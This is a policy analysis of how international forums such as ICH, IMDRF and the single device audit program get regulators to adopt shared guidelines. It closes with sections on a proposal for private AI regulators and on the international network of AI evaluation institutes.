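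A nonbinding guideline can enter practice directly through a regulator's inspectors. EMA trained its good clinical practice inspectors on E6(R3) in October 2024, about three months before ICH adopted it, and again in May 2025, before it took effect. Twomey, who headed the agency's inspections, had also chaired the group that wrote the guideline's principles. A European sponsor that treated the guideline as optional would have faced inspectors who knew it well.

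Some evidence suggests that companies do better when they listen to regulators early. *Guidance to R&D programmes* (2018), a presentation on European scientific advice, cites a 2015 analysis by Hofer and colleagues. Among companies that obtained EMA's advice, almost 90% of those that followed it received a positive opinion on their medicine, compared with 40% of those that did not. These figures concern advice on individual products, not general guidelines. They also exaggerate the effect of following advice, since companies with promising medicines and experienced staff may find it easier to follow. Even so, the difference gives managers a strong reason to follow the agency's recommendations.

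Researchers have less reason to follow ICH's advice when they do not need a product approved. A reviewer's future opinion matters little to a university hospital that compares two old drugs, for example, because it may never apply to sell anything. Many such researchers adopted the good clinical practice guideline anyway, so the power to approve products cannot fully explain why it spread. Britain now requires them by law to follow the guideline's principles, but lets them depart from details in its annexes if they record a sound reason. For trials that support an application to sell a medicine, the MHRA expects compliance with the annexes as well.

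## How fully authorities follow the guidance, and why

ICH has commissioned three surveys of whether regulators follow its guidelines. Most regulators say they do, and most large drug companies agree. But even the oldest members score much lower on applying some recent guidelines than on implementing them. Members of the IMDRF, the device forum, assess themselves and report full implementation a little over half the time.

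### The surveys of medicines regulators

ICH (2019) announced that an independent third party had run the first survey early that year. The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a British forum for companies and regulators that belongs to the information company Clarivate, ran the next two.

The surveys measure separately whether an authority has implemented a guideline and whether it adheres to it. Adherence means applying the guideline adequately in daily work, without unjustified changes. Each authority described its own position, companies gave their view of the same authority, and the surveyors compared the answers.

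| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities | 15 | 10 | 19 |
| Founding and standing members included | Yes | No | Yes |
| Companies | 32 | 30 | 26 |

In 2019 nearly every authority had implemented the three guidelines that ICH now requires for admission (Brennan, 2019, *ICH Survey Shows Wide Adoption of Guidelines Among Regulators, Industry*). Authorities said they had adopted most guidelines unchanged. Observers made the most changes, and the founding and standing members made the fewest. The guidelines that authorities changed more often included two of the admission guidelines, on stability testing and on active ingredients. All the authorities defended their changes as clarifications that added no requirements.

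Companies mostly agreed with the authorities about what the authorities had implemented. They disagreed mainly about E2B, which covers reports of individual side effects, and M8, which covers the electronic version of the Common Technical Document. Both guidelines govern electronic files, and a company finds out quickly if a regulator's computers will not accept a file.

The 2021 survey covered 55 guidelines and left out the five oldest regulators. CIRS again found strong implementation, but Q12, on changes after approval, and two other recent guidelines lagged. Eglovitch (2021), in *ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation*, lists four reasons for the slow uptake of two older guidelines on safety reporting and medical terms:

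- the guidelines contained additional requirements;
- agencies lacked the capacity to implement them;
- they conflicted with local requirements;
- people did not understand them well enough.

All 19 authorities answered the 2024 survey of 64 guidelines, along with 70% of the companies that CIRS approached. GMP Publishing reports the results by group for the five Tier 2 guidelines, which new members should implement first after joining, and for the rest, which are in Tier 3.

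| Group | Guidelines | Implementation | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 founding and standing members | Selected Tier 3 | 86–100% | 28–86% |
| 10 newer members | Tier 2 | 40–100% for both together | |
| 10 newer members | Tier 3 | 5–95% for both together | |

Nine of the ten newer members implemented and adhered to at least 80% of the Tier 2 guidelines, and seven did so for at least half of the Tier 3 guidelines. Among observers, RAPS reports that Argentina, Nigeria and South Africa had all implemented the stability and clinical practice guidelines, and that two of the three had implemented the guideline on active ingredients.

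ICH also reported that Tier 3 implementation rose from 70% in 2021 to 79% in 2024, mainly because Brazil, China and Turkey caught up. The 79% is too high to be the average for the ten newer members. None of them was above 95%, three were below 50%, and one of those three was at 5%, so the ten could have averaged at most about 77%. The 73% reported for Tier 2 is too low to be their average, which must have been at least 76%. ICH probably calculated both trends for a different set of authorities. The trends are reasonable evidence that implementation improved, but not of how fully the average member implements the guidance.

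The most surprising result is the low adherence among the founding and standing members, who had the most influence over the guidelines. Adherence was lowest for S1B(R1), which sometimes lets companies skip the two-year rat study, and for three other guidelines on safety data, laboratory measurements and continuous manufacturing. ICH finished all four only in 2022. Companies can't tell whether a regulator respects a guideline until they have used it, and few would have done so within two years, which probably explains part of the gap. EMA cites the same study as evidence that the EU adheres to ICH guidelines without unjustified changes. This may well be right for the EU, but at least one of the five authorities scored only 28%.

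### The device forum's own record

The IMDRF publishes a list of which members have implemented which documents. The latest edition, IMDRF (2026), dates from 1 September and covers 35 documents. A member counts a document as implemented if it follows all the relevant elements, concepts and principles. "Partly implemented" means the member has left something out or applies the document to fewer products. There is no separate score for adherence.

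| Member | Implemented | Partly implemented | Not implemented or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Switzerland | 28 | 3 | 4 |
| Singapore | 24 | 6 | 5 |
| China | 23 | 11 | 1 |
| Australia | 22 | 10 | 3 |
| United States | 21 | 14 | 0 |
| Brazil | 20 | 6 | 9 |
| South Korea | 17 | 18 | 0 |
| Russia | 13 | 17 | 5 |
| Canada | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| Japan | 9 | 22 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 20 | 13 |
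| All twelve | 221 (53%) | 143 (34%) | 56 (13%) |

Three of the GHTF's five founding authorities are in the top half of the table, but Canada and Japan are near the bottom. A regulator that helped start the work evidently won't always adopt all of it.

Twenty months after the IMDRF published its machine learning principles, nine of its twelve members claimed to have fully implemented them, Australia claimed partial implementation, and Brazil and Russia had not implemented them. Britain, whose regulator helped write the original version, says it has fully implemented only one other document. Implementation is also easy to claim because the ten principles are general, and a regulator may already be following them without changing anything.

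The shared table of contents for device applications did worse, although regulators can usually adopt one without new legislation. Only five members had fully implemented the version for ordinary devices, and five, including the EU and Japan, had not implemented it at all. In the EU, private certification companies check most of the riskier devices, so there is no central regulator to receive applications and ask companies to rearrange them. A shared document also has to fit the way each country reviews devices.

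### What self-reports can prove

Regulators' own reports are good evidence of what they have formally adopted, because companies can check whether a guideline appears in an authority's published rules. The reports are also fairly believable when they admit a shortfall, since an authority gains little prestige by reporting that it has adopted only two of 35 documents.

These grades are poor evidence for comparing countries. Britain applied EU device law for decades before it left the EU, although the EU's 2017 regulation had not taken full effect by then. The gap of 30 documents to two seems too large for differences in law alone to explain, and British officials may grade more strictly.

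China's score shows a similar problem over time. NMPA's *Implementation of IMDRF document in China* (2025), a presentation by the Chinese regulator, counts 16 documents as implemented and 15 as partly implemented in the August 2024 edition. Two years later China reported 23 as implemented, having upgraded six old documents and added the new machine learning principles. Five of the six upgraded documents concern how a regulator recognizes and supervises outside organizations that review devices, and Brazil and Singapore mark all five as not applicable. It is unclear from the grades alone whether China changed its practice or its reading of "all relevant elements".

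ICH's surveys are stronger because companies can contradict the regulators, and a company that faces extra demands has a good reason to complain. But the regulators also have a reason to overstate how fully they follow the guidelines, since ICH uses the results to decide which newer members may stand for election to the management committee. The companies surveyed also don't represent the whole industry. All 30 in the 2021 survey developed new medicines, and most were global, so CIRS did not hear from makers of generics, who also have to follow many of the quality guidelines. A better test would compare regulators' questions about a sample of real applications with the guidelines, but that would require access to confidential files.

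A regulator can also implement a guideline that companies hardly use. Q12 lets a company specify "established conditions", the parts of its manufacturing process that it may not change without telling the regulator, so that it can change the rest more freely. A speaker quoted by ISPE thought that American law was broad enough to accommodate the guideline and that other countries would need a supportive legal basis. *Implementation of Established Conditions and Use of Quality by Design Principles* reports low use even in the United States, based on a survey by the Japanese manufacturers' association that 60 of 66 companies answered. Of the 21 that had applied for approval of a new drug there since ICH adopted Q12, only four had defined established conditions. Of the 20 that had applied in Europe, one had.

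### Whether the guidelines bring medicines sooner

Supporters of ICH hope that companies will apply for approval sooner in countries that accept the same evidence as other countries. *Harmonizing health* (2025), by researchers at CIRS and the drug company Sanofi, tested this with data from 14 multinational companies. The researchers measured submission lag, the time between a medicine's first approval anywhere and its maker's application to a particular regulator. They compared each country's median lag before it first took part in ICH, as a member or observer, with its median for 2022, using a moving three-year window to smooth out annual swings.

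| Country | Status in ICH | Change in median lag (days) |
|---|---|---|
| China | Member | −622 |
| Brazil | Member | −289 |
| Indonesia | Observer | −279 |
| Taiwan | Member | −73 or −143 |
| Saudi Arabia | Member | −71 |
| Singapore | Member | +12 |
| India | Observer | +40 |
| Malaysia | Observer | +43 |
| South Korea | Member | +77 |

There are two figures for Taiwan because the article's text and chart disagree. With either figure, the lag fell in five countries and rose in four. The abstract's claim that ICH membership had a "positive impact" is too strong. The study had no comparison group of countries that stayed out of ICH, and one of the largest improvements was in Indonesia, which is an observer and has no duty to implement anything.

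China's large improvement has other likely causes besides joining ICH. *Bridging the new drug access gap between China and the United States* cites research showing that Chinese patients used to get new drugs a median of 3.7 years after patients in the United States or EU. From 2015 the Chinese regulator introduced faster reviews for priority drugs, conditional approval based on early evidence, and simpler permission for clinical trials. China joined ICH in 2017, in the middle of these reforms. Joining may have helped the reforms, but in a before-and-after comparison the whole improvement counts as an effect of ICH.

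The date a country joined is also a poor guide to when its requirements changed, since regulators adopt some guidelines before joining and others years later. Two studies report opposite trends for South Korea. *Harmonizing health* finds that submission lag rose by 63%, while *Drug Lag and Associated Factors for Approved Drugs in Korea*, a study of 424 drugs approved from 2000 to 2019, finds that the delay between American and Korean approval fell significantly after 2015. The studies cover different drugs and years, and the second includes the time regulators spent on review.

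Companies' commercial plans may matter more than the guidelines. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* attributes later approval in many countries mainly to late applications, not slow reviews. In 2022, companies applied to EMA a median of 66 days after applying to the first regulator, to Japan's agency after 71 days, to Canada's after 205 and to Switzerland's after 270. All four regulators had belonged to ICH or observed it since 1990, so they had long shared most of its guidelines. Canada and Switzerland are much smaller markets, and a company with limited staff will usually apply first where it expects to sell most.

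There is some evidence that ICH has reduced repeated experiments. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy*, a 2026 review, credits the S12 guideline with materially reducing country-specific requirements for animal studies that track where a gene therapy travels in the body. Fewer separate requirements should mean fewer repeated studies, but measuring the reduction would require counting studies before and after the guideline. The research Berman reviewed suggests that ICH has raised costs for small local companies.

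The causal evidence is therefore thin. Researchers could improve it by using ICH's public table of implementation dates. Regulators adopted the same guideline in different years, so they could check whether companies started applying sooner after each adoption, compared with countries that had not yet acted. Even that comparison would not be a clean experiment, because regulators choose when to adopt, often as part of wider reforms.

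### How regulators persuade each other

Legal scholars have debated more broadly why such networks work. Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, argues that regulators can only persuade each other, but they have legal authority over companies at home, so an official who is convinced at a meeting can go home and act. Regulators in a network also help write the solution they will later apply, whereas a diplomat who signs a treaty usually has to wait for other officials to carry it out.

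Slaughter draws on Kal Raustiala's study of networks among securities, competition and environmental regulators, which found that rules tend to spread from stronger regulators to weaker ones. The US securities regulator, for example, began reaching out to foreign agencies in the early 1980s. It trained hundreds of their officials, signed cooperation agreements and, when partners lacked the necessary powers, generally asked them to seek new laws. Countries that were building a regulatory system from scratch often wanted this help. Raustiala also pointed to network effects. A shared rule becomes more useful as more regulators adopt it, so each new adopter gives the others a stronger reason to join.

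Raustiala argues that regulators converge more fully on one model when one agency dominates the field. The American agency dominated securities regulation. In competition law, the European Commission was a serious rival to the American authorities, and countries split into groups, with Eastern Europe following the EU and Mexico moving toward the United States. Medicines regulation in 1990 was more like competition law than securities regulation, because none of the three founding regions could expect the other two to copy its rules.

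Slaughter admits that she cannot support her claims about impact systematically, and generalizes from groups of examples. Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, is more skeptical. He accepts that networks can solve fairly simple problems when countries want the same thing, but expects them to struggle when the choice of rule favors some countries over others, or when a country can gain by breaking the rule. Regulators answer to their own legislatures, and their networks cannot monitor or enforce agreements. Verdier supports this with case studies of securities, banking and competition networks that others had considered successful.

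*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a reply on the law blog Opinio Juris, argues that critics should judge networks against real treaties, many of which countries ignore, rather than against perfect compliance. It also argues that coordination is an achievement in itself, since people sign most contracts because both sides expect to benefit. Still, it gives networks only "two cheers". The Basel Committee, the main network of banking regulators, had little to offer when the financial crisis came.

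### Two authorities and one rule

A small example shows why the kind of problem matters. Suppose two authorities, A and B, each have their own format for applications. A shared format would be worth 8 points to each, because companies would apply sooner and reviewers could compare notes. An authority that changes its format loses 3 points to training and software. If both keep their own formats, each scores 0. In each cell, A's score comes first.

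| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's format** | 8, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's format** | −3, −3 | 5, 8 |

Both authorities gain from any shared format, but each would prefer the other to switch. If they cannot talk, each may keep its own format and hope that the other switches. If A keeps its own format with probability *p*, B expects 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*) from switching and 8(1 − *p*) from keeping its own. These are equal when *p* is 11/16, and the same is true for A. If both keep their own formats with that probability, they end up with different formats 57% of the time, and each gains only 2.5 points on average.

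A forum can fix this without any power to punish. Once A and B agree to use A's format, B gets 5 points instead of the 8 it hoped for, but it would get 0 if it went back to its old format. Neither side has a reason to cheat. They can also share the gains by using A's format this year and B's preferred test method next year, for an average of 6.5 points each. ICH works on many guidelines at once, which makes such trades easier.

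Now suppose A and B have both promised to require a long, expensive safety study. If one quietly drops the requirement, it attracts trials and investment from the other.

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A breaks it** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of people who would all do better by cooperating but are each tempted not to. A and B each gain 2 points by breaking the rule, whatever the other does. So both break it and get 3 points each, instead of the 6 each they would get if both kept it. A guideline to keep the rule doesn't change these numbers, but a 3-point penalty for breaking it would. A would then get 5 points for breaking the rule and 6 for keeping it if B kept it, or 0 for breaking it and 1 for keeping it if B broke it. The same would be true for B.

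Repeated meetings can partly replace a penalty. Suppose each authority keeps the rule until the other breaks it, and then drops it for good. Let *d* be how much an authority values next year's points compared with this year's, from 0 to 1. Keeping the rule is worth 6/(1 − *d*), while breaking it is worth 8 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*). An authority therefore keeps the rule if *d* is at least 0.4, which should be easy for a patient regulator. If the other side takes two years to notice a breach, the threshold rises to about 0.63. Cooperation without sanctions therefore depends on noticing violations quickly, but ICH's surveys came two and then three years apart, and adherence is what outsiders find hardest to see.

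Market size changes both results. Suppose A has most of the world's sales, so that sharing a format is worth 20 points to B but only 2 to A. Changing formats still subtracts 3 points, so A would lose a point by adopting B's format, while B would gain 17 by adopting A's. A will therefore never change, and its format becomes the common one with little negotiation. This is Raustiala's pattern of rules spreading from strong regulators, and it helps explain why a newcomer such as Egypt would adopt ICH's whole quality series at once.

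In the safety example, a large market can also provide the missing penalty. If A refuses to accept trials run under B's weaker rule, and B loses 4 points as a result, B's reward for cheating falls from 8 to 4 and it does better to comply. B can't deter A in the same way, because if A loses only half a point from B's refusal, it still gets 7.5 by cheating. The banking network had this problem when the United States grew reluctant to follow the Basel Committee, which then rewrote its rules in a way that promised to benefit American banks.

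Most of ICH's work looks more like the choice of format than like the safety study. Companies want to run one set of tests, and a regulator that insists on different ones risks getting new medicines later. Disputes over safety standards are harder to classify, because the scores count only what the authorities want. Two regulators that worry about their countries' drug industries may agree on a weaker test, and neither will have a reason to break the agreement. That agreement can be stable and still be bad for patients, who are not players in the game.

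The device forum's record gives Verdier's theory some support. Ten of the twelve members have fully implemented the shared terms for reporting device problems, and ten have fully implemented the definitions used in clinical evidence. Only four have fully implemented the guidance on clinical studies done after a device goes on sale, and those studies cost manufacturers money. But only five have fully adopted the table of contents for applications, even though it is almost purely a coordination problem.

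### The conditions that seem to matter

The cases suggest four conditions that help a forum without sanctions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Why it should help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal gatekeepers | A company follows guidance from the agency that can keep its product off the market | Fairly good for companies that need approval |
| Companies that want one application | They supply experts, press governments to adopt the guidelines, and complain about deviations | Good on companies' motives; mixed on whether they then apply sooner |
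| Shared scientific training | Experts who judge evidence in the same way can agree more easily | Weak |
| Repeated meetings | Regulators can trade concessions and remember who broke a promise | Mostly theory and participants' accounts |

The gatekeeper condition has the most support, because we can trace how approval laws and inspections give a guideline practical force. But some academic researchers adopted good clinical practice voluntarily, so the condition isn't strictly necessary.

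Training might help, since the 2021 survey found that poor understanding was one reason for slow uptake. But offering courses may not be enough. DIA Global Forum's *Meeting Highlights* describes a survey of 15 companies about E17, ICH's guideline on trials that span several regions. Fourteen reported medium or high awareness of the guideline, and ten were willing to change their processes. But most did not use ICH's training materials. Some had never heard of them, and others found them too general to help in practice.

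The effect of repeated meetings is hard to test because every successful forum holds them. Newer ICH members implemented more guidelines between 2019 and 2024, while they were meeting twice a year. But during those years ICH also published their scores, offered training, and made eligibility for committee seats depend on implementation. Any of these could have caused the improvement.

Even together, the conditions don't guarantee full implementation. Device regulators control access to their markets, meet regularly, and deal with companies that would like to send the same file everywhere, yet they report fully implementing only 53% of what they agreed. The reasons medicines regulators gave in 2021 probably apply to devices too, especially conflicts with local requirements and a shortage of staff. A forum can choose topics that don't conflict with local requirements, but adding staff requires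 funding.

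## How device regulators came to rely on one shared audit

Five device regulators rely on the same audits of manufacturers, although their countries' laws still differ. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a private auditing organization checks a company against the rules of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, skipping any country where the company does not plan to sell. The audit covers the company's quality system, meaning the procedures it uses to design and make devices, control suppliers and handle complaints. Each regulator still decides whether a device may go on sale.

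The IMDRF set up a working group on a shared audit at its first meeting, in Singapore in 2012, according to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* (2025). Australia, Brazil, Canada and the United States signed a statement of cooperation that year, and Japan joined in 2015 (Bouchra (2026), in *Medical Device Single Audit Program*).

### From recognition to report

An auditing organization first needs recognition from the regulators, who review its documents, visit its head office and watch it carry out three audits. Officials from about two of the countries do the on-site work, and all five regulators then decide together, according to slides by the Japanese agency, PMDA (2026). Recognition applies in all five countries and runs in four-year cycles, with an assessment every year and further observed audits. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions*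 (2022) explains that officials who watch an audit may not coach the auditors, and that they judge the auditors' work, not the manufacturer's.

The auditors follow a public manual that divides the audit into seven processes:

- management;
- measurement, analysis and improvement;
- design and development;
- production and service;
- purchasing;
- marketing authorization and registration of facilities;
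- reports of adverse events and safety notices.

Each process contains a series of tasks. Most tasks come from ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, and the manual lists any extra national requirements beside them. Lewandowski-Walker's *Overview Of The MDSAP Audit Process* gives an example. If a company has changed a manufacturing process to correct a problem, the auditor confirms that the company looked for new risks and, where necessary, proved again that the process works. The auditor then checks further requirements on the same point in Australian, Canadian and Japanese law.

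Auditors grade each failure on a scale that goes up to 5. A failure that directly affects the device gets a higher grade than one in record-keeping, and the grade rises if an earlier audit found the same failure. Because auditors share this scale, a regulator in Brazil can tell how serious a finding is without knowing the auditor. The auditing organization writes its report on a standard form, decides whether to issue a certificate, and sends the results to the regulators.

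### What the pilot found

The pilot ran from 1 January 2014 to 31 December 2016. It was open to the 13 organizations that already audited manufacturers for Canada. By the end, three had full recognition, eight had permission to conduct the audits that officials would watch, and two were still waiting. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017) compares the results with targets that the regulators had set themselves. The main ones were:

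| Test | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that met the program's requirements | More than 70% | 88% of 108 reports |
| Reports that all the regulators could use for decisions | More than 80% | 59% of 61 reports |
| Agreement among regulators about the same report | More than 80% | Test dropped |
| Manufacturing sites taking part | About 330 | 161 |

The second test left out Canada, which uses the certificates, not the reports. Three of the other four regulators individually met the target. Many of the remaining reports became usable once the auditors supplied more information, and the regulators changed the report form to ask for more detail.

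The regulators said they dropped the third test because each regulator reviews reports against different criteria. This is only partly convincing, since the test concerned quality-system requirements that the countries shared. The regulators also counted two other tests as passed largely because nobody had formally asked for changes to the audit tasks or the assessments of auditors, which is weak evidence that the tasks and assessments worked well.

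The program's governing council nevertheless concluded that the pilot had shown the idea was viable, and full operation began in January 2017. The decision had some practical support. Brazil had issued its first factory certificate based on a shared audit in November 2015, and Canada its first device licence in January 2016, according to AFDO (2016), an association of food and drug officials. But few manufacturers had volunteered, which Ramaley (2017), who worked for a manufacturer, called a key disappointment.

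Canada made the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) compulsory on 1 January 2019, replacing its own audit scheme as it had announced in December 2015. The number of participating sites rose from 229 in early 2017 to 3,734 in early 2019. In *Remarks by Associate Commissioner Mark Abdoo at the MDSAP Forum*, Abdoo (2022) credits Canada's requirement for part of the program's growth. The number of sites took about seven more years to double, reaching 7,646 active sites by March 2026, when the program had 15 auditing organizations. The regulators stopped taking applications from new auditors in September 2025 and were still assessing the candidates in February 2026.

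### How far each regulator relies on the audits

Canada relies on the program most. A manufacturer needs a certificate to hold a Canadian licence for any device above the lowest risk class. No other member makes the program compulsory, according to Emergo by UL's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Global QMS Progress* (2025).

| Authority | How it uses the audits | What it can still do |
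|---|---|---|
| Canada | Requires a certificate for devices in Classes II to IV | Decide on each licence |
| Brazil | Uses reports to grant the factory certificates it requires for Classes III and IV | Inspect the site or suspend the product after an urgent notice from an auditor |
| United States | Can take participating sites off its list for routine inspections | Inspect for a specific reason, and check radiation controls itself |
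| Japan | May waive its own on-site audit | Decide case by case |
| Australia | Uses audit results as evidence about a quality system | Make its own decision on compliance |
| South Korea (affiliate) | May review documents instead of visiting | Visit if the audit found one Grade 5 failure or at least two at Grade 4 |

The entry for Japan follows *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices*. *Using MDSAP in reliance*, a presentation to an IMDRF workshop (Ishibashi, 2026), reports a 2024 survey in Japan in which 85% of responding organizations had been able to reduce on-site audits, but only 67.5% saw a cost benefit. Some companies evidently had fewer visits without saving money, perhaps because a broad audit takes more preparation than a narrow one.

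The program may be most valuable to the FDA abroad. In fiscal year 2025, 65% of the program's audits took place outside the United States, compared with 21% of the agency's own inspections, according to FDA figures from the same workshop. The FDA can also use an audit report to close some warning letters or lift an import alert, and it can ask an auditor to follow up on a whistleblower's complaint.

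South Korea received 54 reports or certificates in 2025 and waived the first on-site inspection in 40 cases. Its rule is unusually clear because a company can tell from its grades whether to expect an inspection. Korean officials still assess the country's additional requirements separately.

### Why agreement on guidance came first

Before the regulators could share an audit, they had to agree on what made an auditor competent and how to grade bad results. FDA's *IMDRF/MDSAP WG and GTHF Documents* lists the texts behind the program. The grading system comes from a 2012 GHTF guideline. The IMDRF then wrote requirements for auditing organizations, their staff and the officials who assess them. It published the criteria for granting and withdrawing recognition in September 2014, the same month as the first audit.

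The regulators could share an audit without identical laws because ISO 13485 gave them a common core and the manual listed the differences. The United States did not base its quality rules on ISO 13485 until February 2026. Abdoo says the program played "an integral role" in drafting that change, so experience with shared audits also helped bring the laws closer together, though other national requirements remain. NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* (2026) reports that the regulators revised the manual the same month to remove references to the old American regulation.

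A regulator can accept a shared audit under its existing powers and get information about a factory without having to visit it. This helps explain why the program got further than many of the IMDRF's documents, which members often implement only in part.

### Why the European Union is still an observer

The program's council has two representatives from each of the five regulators and decides by consensus. Below them are four official observers (the European Union, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the WHO) and eight affiliates (Argentina, Israel, Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan). Affiliates use the audits but have no say in how the program runs. Under FDA's *MDSAP Roles and Responsibilities* (2024), a regulator must spend at least three years as an affiliate before it can become an observer, and two more before it can apply for full membership.

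Members of the shared audit program exchange unpublished information about companies, so each needs a confidentiality agreement with all the others. FDAnews' *EU to Observe IMDRF Single Audit Program* quotes an FDA official as saying that this requirement kept EU countries out, and also mentions differing standards among the EU's then 28 member states. The 2024 rules still require these agreements for full members but let the EU observe without them.

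A full member should also be able to supply at least two full-time staff, and it must use the audits in its own system without needing changes to the manual. The second requirement is awkward for the EU, where private certification companies already audit manufacturers under detailed European rules. MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026) reports that European officials are comparing those rules with the manual and drafting a report form that would satisfy both. The work "will still require time", and the industry association is asking companies to let officials watch combined audits. Citeline's *Time For EU To Become Full Member Of Global Single Audit Program* reports that European manufacturers want the EU to join fully. Britain and South Korea have also expressed interest in full membership.

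### Who checks the auditors

Manufacturers choose and pay their auditors, so an auditing organization has a commercial reason to be lenient. The regulators' main protection is that they can refuse or withdraw recognition, and the organization would then lose its business in all five countries. Regulators also read its reports, investigate complaints and watch some of its audits.

Officials watch very few of the audits. DQS, one of the auditing organizations, reports 31,426 audits across the program between January 2018 and May 2025. If 15 organizations had shared them equally, each would have done about 280 a year. In an ordinary year, the program requires officials to watch one audit by each organization, plus one for each of its important branch offices. Auditors also know when officials are watching and may be more careful. Reading the reports is probably a better check on routine work,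 but officials cannot tell from a report what the auditor failed to look for.

Auditing organizations now also pay into the program. In 2022 the regulators charged no application fees and were still working out how to recover their costs. In 2025 they announced that auditing organizations would contribute. A steady income should help pay for supervision, though regulators may find it harder to remove an organization that helps fund them.

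Because regulators keep the right to inspect, a manufacturer can pay for a shared audit, pass it and still receive a visit from the FDA. Without that right, however, regulators would have to accept a private company's judgment even when they had reason to doubt it, and few would have joined. National requirements also limit the savings from a shared audit, although a company can leave out countries where it does not intend to sell.

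It is hard to say whether the program has made devices safer. The figures that regulators presented in 2025 and 2026 count sites, audits and avoided visits, not recalls or injuries. The regulators also do not publish a list of participating manufacturers, so outsiders cannot easily compare their safety records with those of other companies.

### The program as a precedent for AI

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, used the program to support a proposal for regulating AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Governments would test the results and could suspend or revoke the licences of private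 regulators that fell short.

Private oversight can fail badly. Credit rating agencies, paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, gave top grades to securities that collapsed in 2008, and the US government barely supervised them. American aviation officials let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed. Clark and Hadfield argued that the device program avoids both mistakes because its auditors are independent companies and governments audit them. They added that a company that captured one government would still have to deal with the others, and that auditors who sell to a world market have more to lose from a bad reputation.

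The program is good evidence that governments with different laws can jointly supervise private inspectors, but much weaker evidence for private regulators that write their own rules. Device auditors follow a manual, written by governments, that specifies individual tasks. Clark and Hadfield, who propose private regulators that write their own rules for AI, acknowledged that the program's standards may be highly prescriptive, but the difference affects the core of their proposal. Governments would have to define safe results for AI and measure them well enough to catch a private regulator whose methods did not work, which the device program has never had to do.

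Clark and Hadfield's argument also depends on governments making participation compulsory. The pilot attracted fewer than half its target number of sites, and participation rose sharply only as Canada's deadline approached. Clark and Hadfield cite the tenfold growth between January 2017 and August 2018 without mentioning that deadline. The growth supports their view that companies should be required to buy oversight, but it does not show that many would buy it voluntarily.

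Competition requires enough customers. The 15 auditing organizations average about 500 sites each, so most can afford to lose a client. Clark and Hadfield warn that a market with only two or three AI developers could not support several competing regulators. A private regulator that got most of its income from one large developer would find it hard to fail that developer. So the proposal looks more promising for the many companies that use AI in their products than for the few that build the most advanced models.

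Governments would also need enough expertise to supervise the private regulators. Device agencies had inspected factories themselves before they shared the work, so their officials could watch an audit and notice what the auditor had missed. A comparable scheme for AI evaluators would need officials who can tell a thorough test of a model from a superficial one. Joint supervision would not remove that need, because if the officials who assessed an evaluator misjudged it, every participating country could rely on its work.

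## What the international network of AI institutes is and what it has issued

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AI Network) brings together the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union. It is newer and looser than the medicines and device forums. Since November 2024 its members have run three joint tests, agreed on a short list of principles, and published one voluntary best-practice document, on automated tests of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots).

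### What the members agreed to do

The founding members were the AI institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched the group in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that AI developers, academics and civil society leaders also attended. The launch came with more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

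The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), dated 21 November, fits on one page. It names four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common best practices for testing, possibly through joint tests and shared results;
- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results;
- inclusion, meaning that members share information and tools with countries at all levels of development.

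Members "plan" to do each of these things, and every item includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so it would be hard for a member to break such a promise.

The statement establishes no voting rules, no rules for admitting new members, no duty for members to apply the group's guidance at home, and no secretariat, all of which ICH has. The AI Network's later announcements add only a coordinator, a role the UK took on in December 2025. The membership was still the original ten in July 2026, and it is unclear how an eleventh country would join.

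A forum can work without such rules for a while, as the GHTF did in its early years. But the AI Network's members have not yet had to settle a serious public disagreement, so nobody knows how they would.

The group took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported that the new name reflected a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives much the same explanation and presents public trust in AI as a condition for wider use. The new name describes the group's output fairly well, because its joint tests had focused on measurement methods from the start. Its members have never agreed on how capable or risky a model must be before a developer should hold it back.

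### What the members can do at home

Most of these institutes test and advise. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. The EU AI Office does similar technical work but also helps enforce the EU's AI Act. After agreeing to a testing method, it may have to judge whether a company has complied with the law, while the British institute can only recommend the method.

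The institutes' resources also differed widely. In 2024 the UK had committed about £100 million to its institute until 2030, while the US institute had $10 million for 2024–2025 and around a dozen staff. Araujo and colleagues also reported criticism that the institutes' work overlapped with that of standards bodies and that the institutes might be less impartial because of their close relations with industry.

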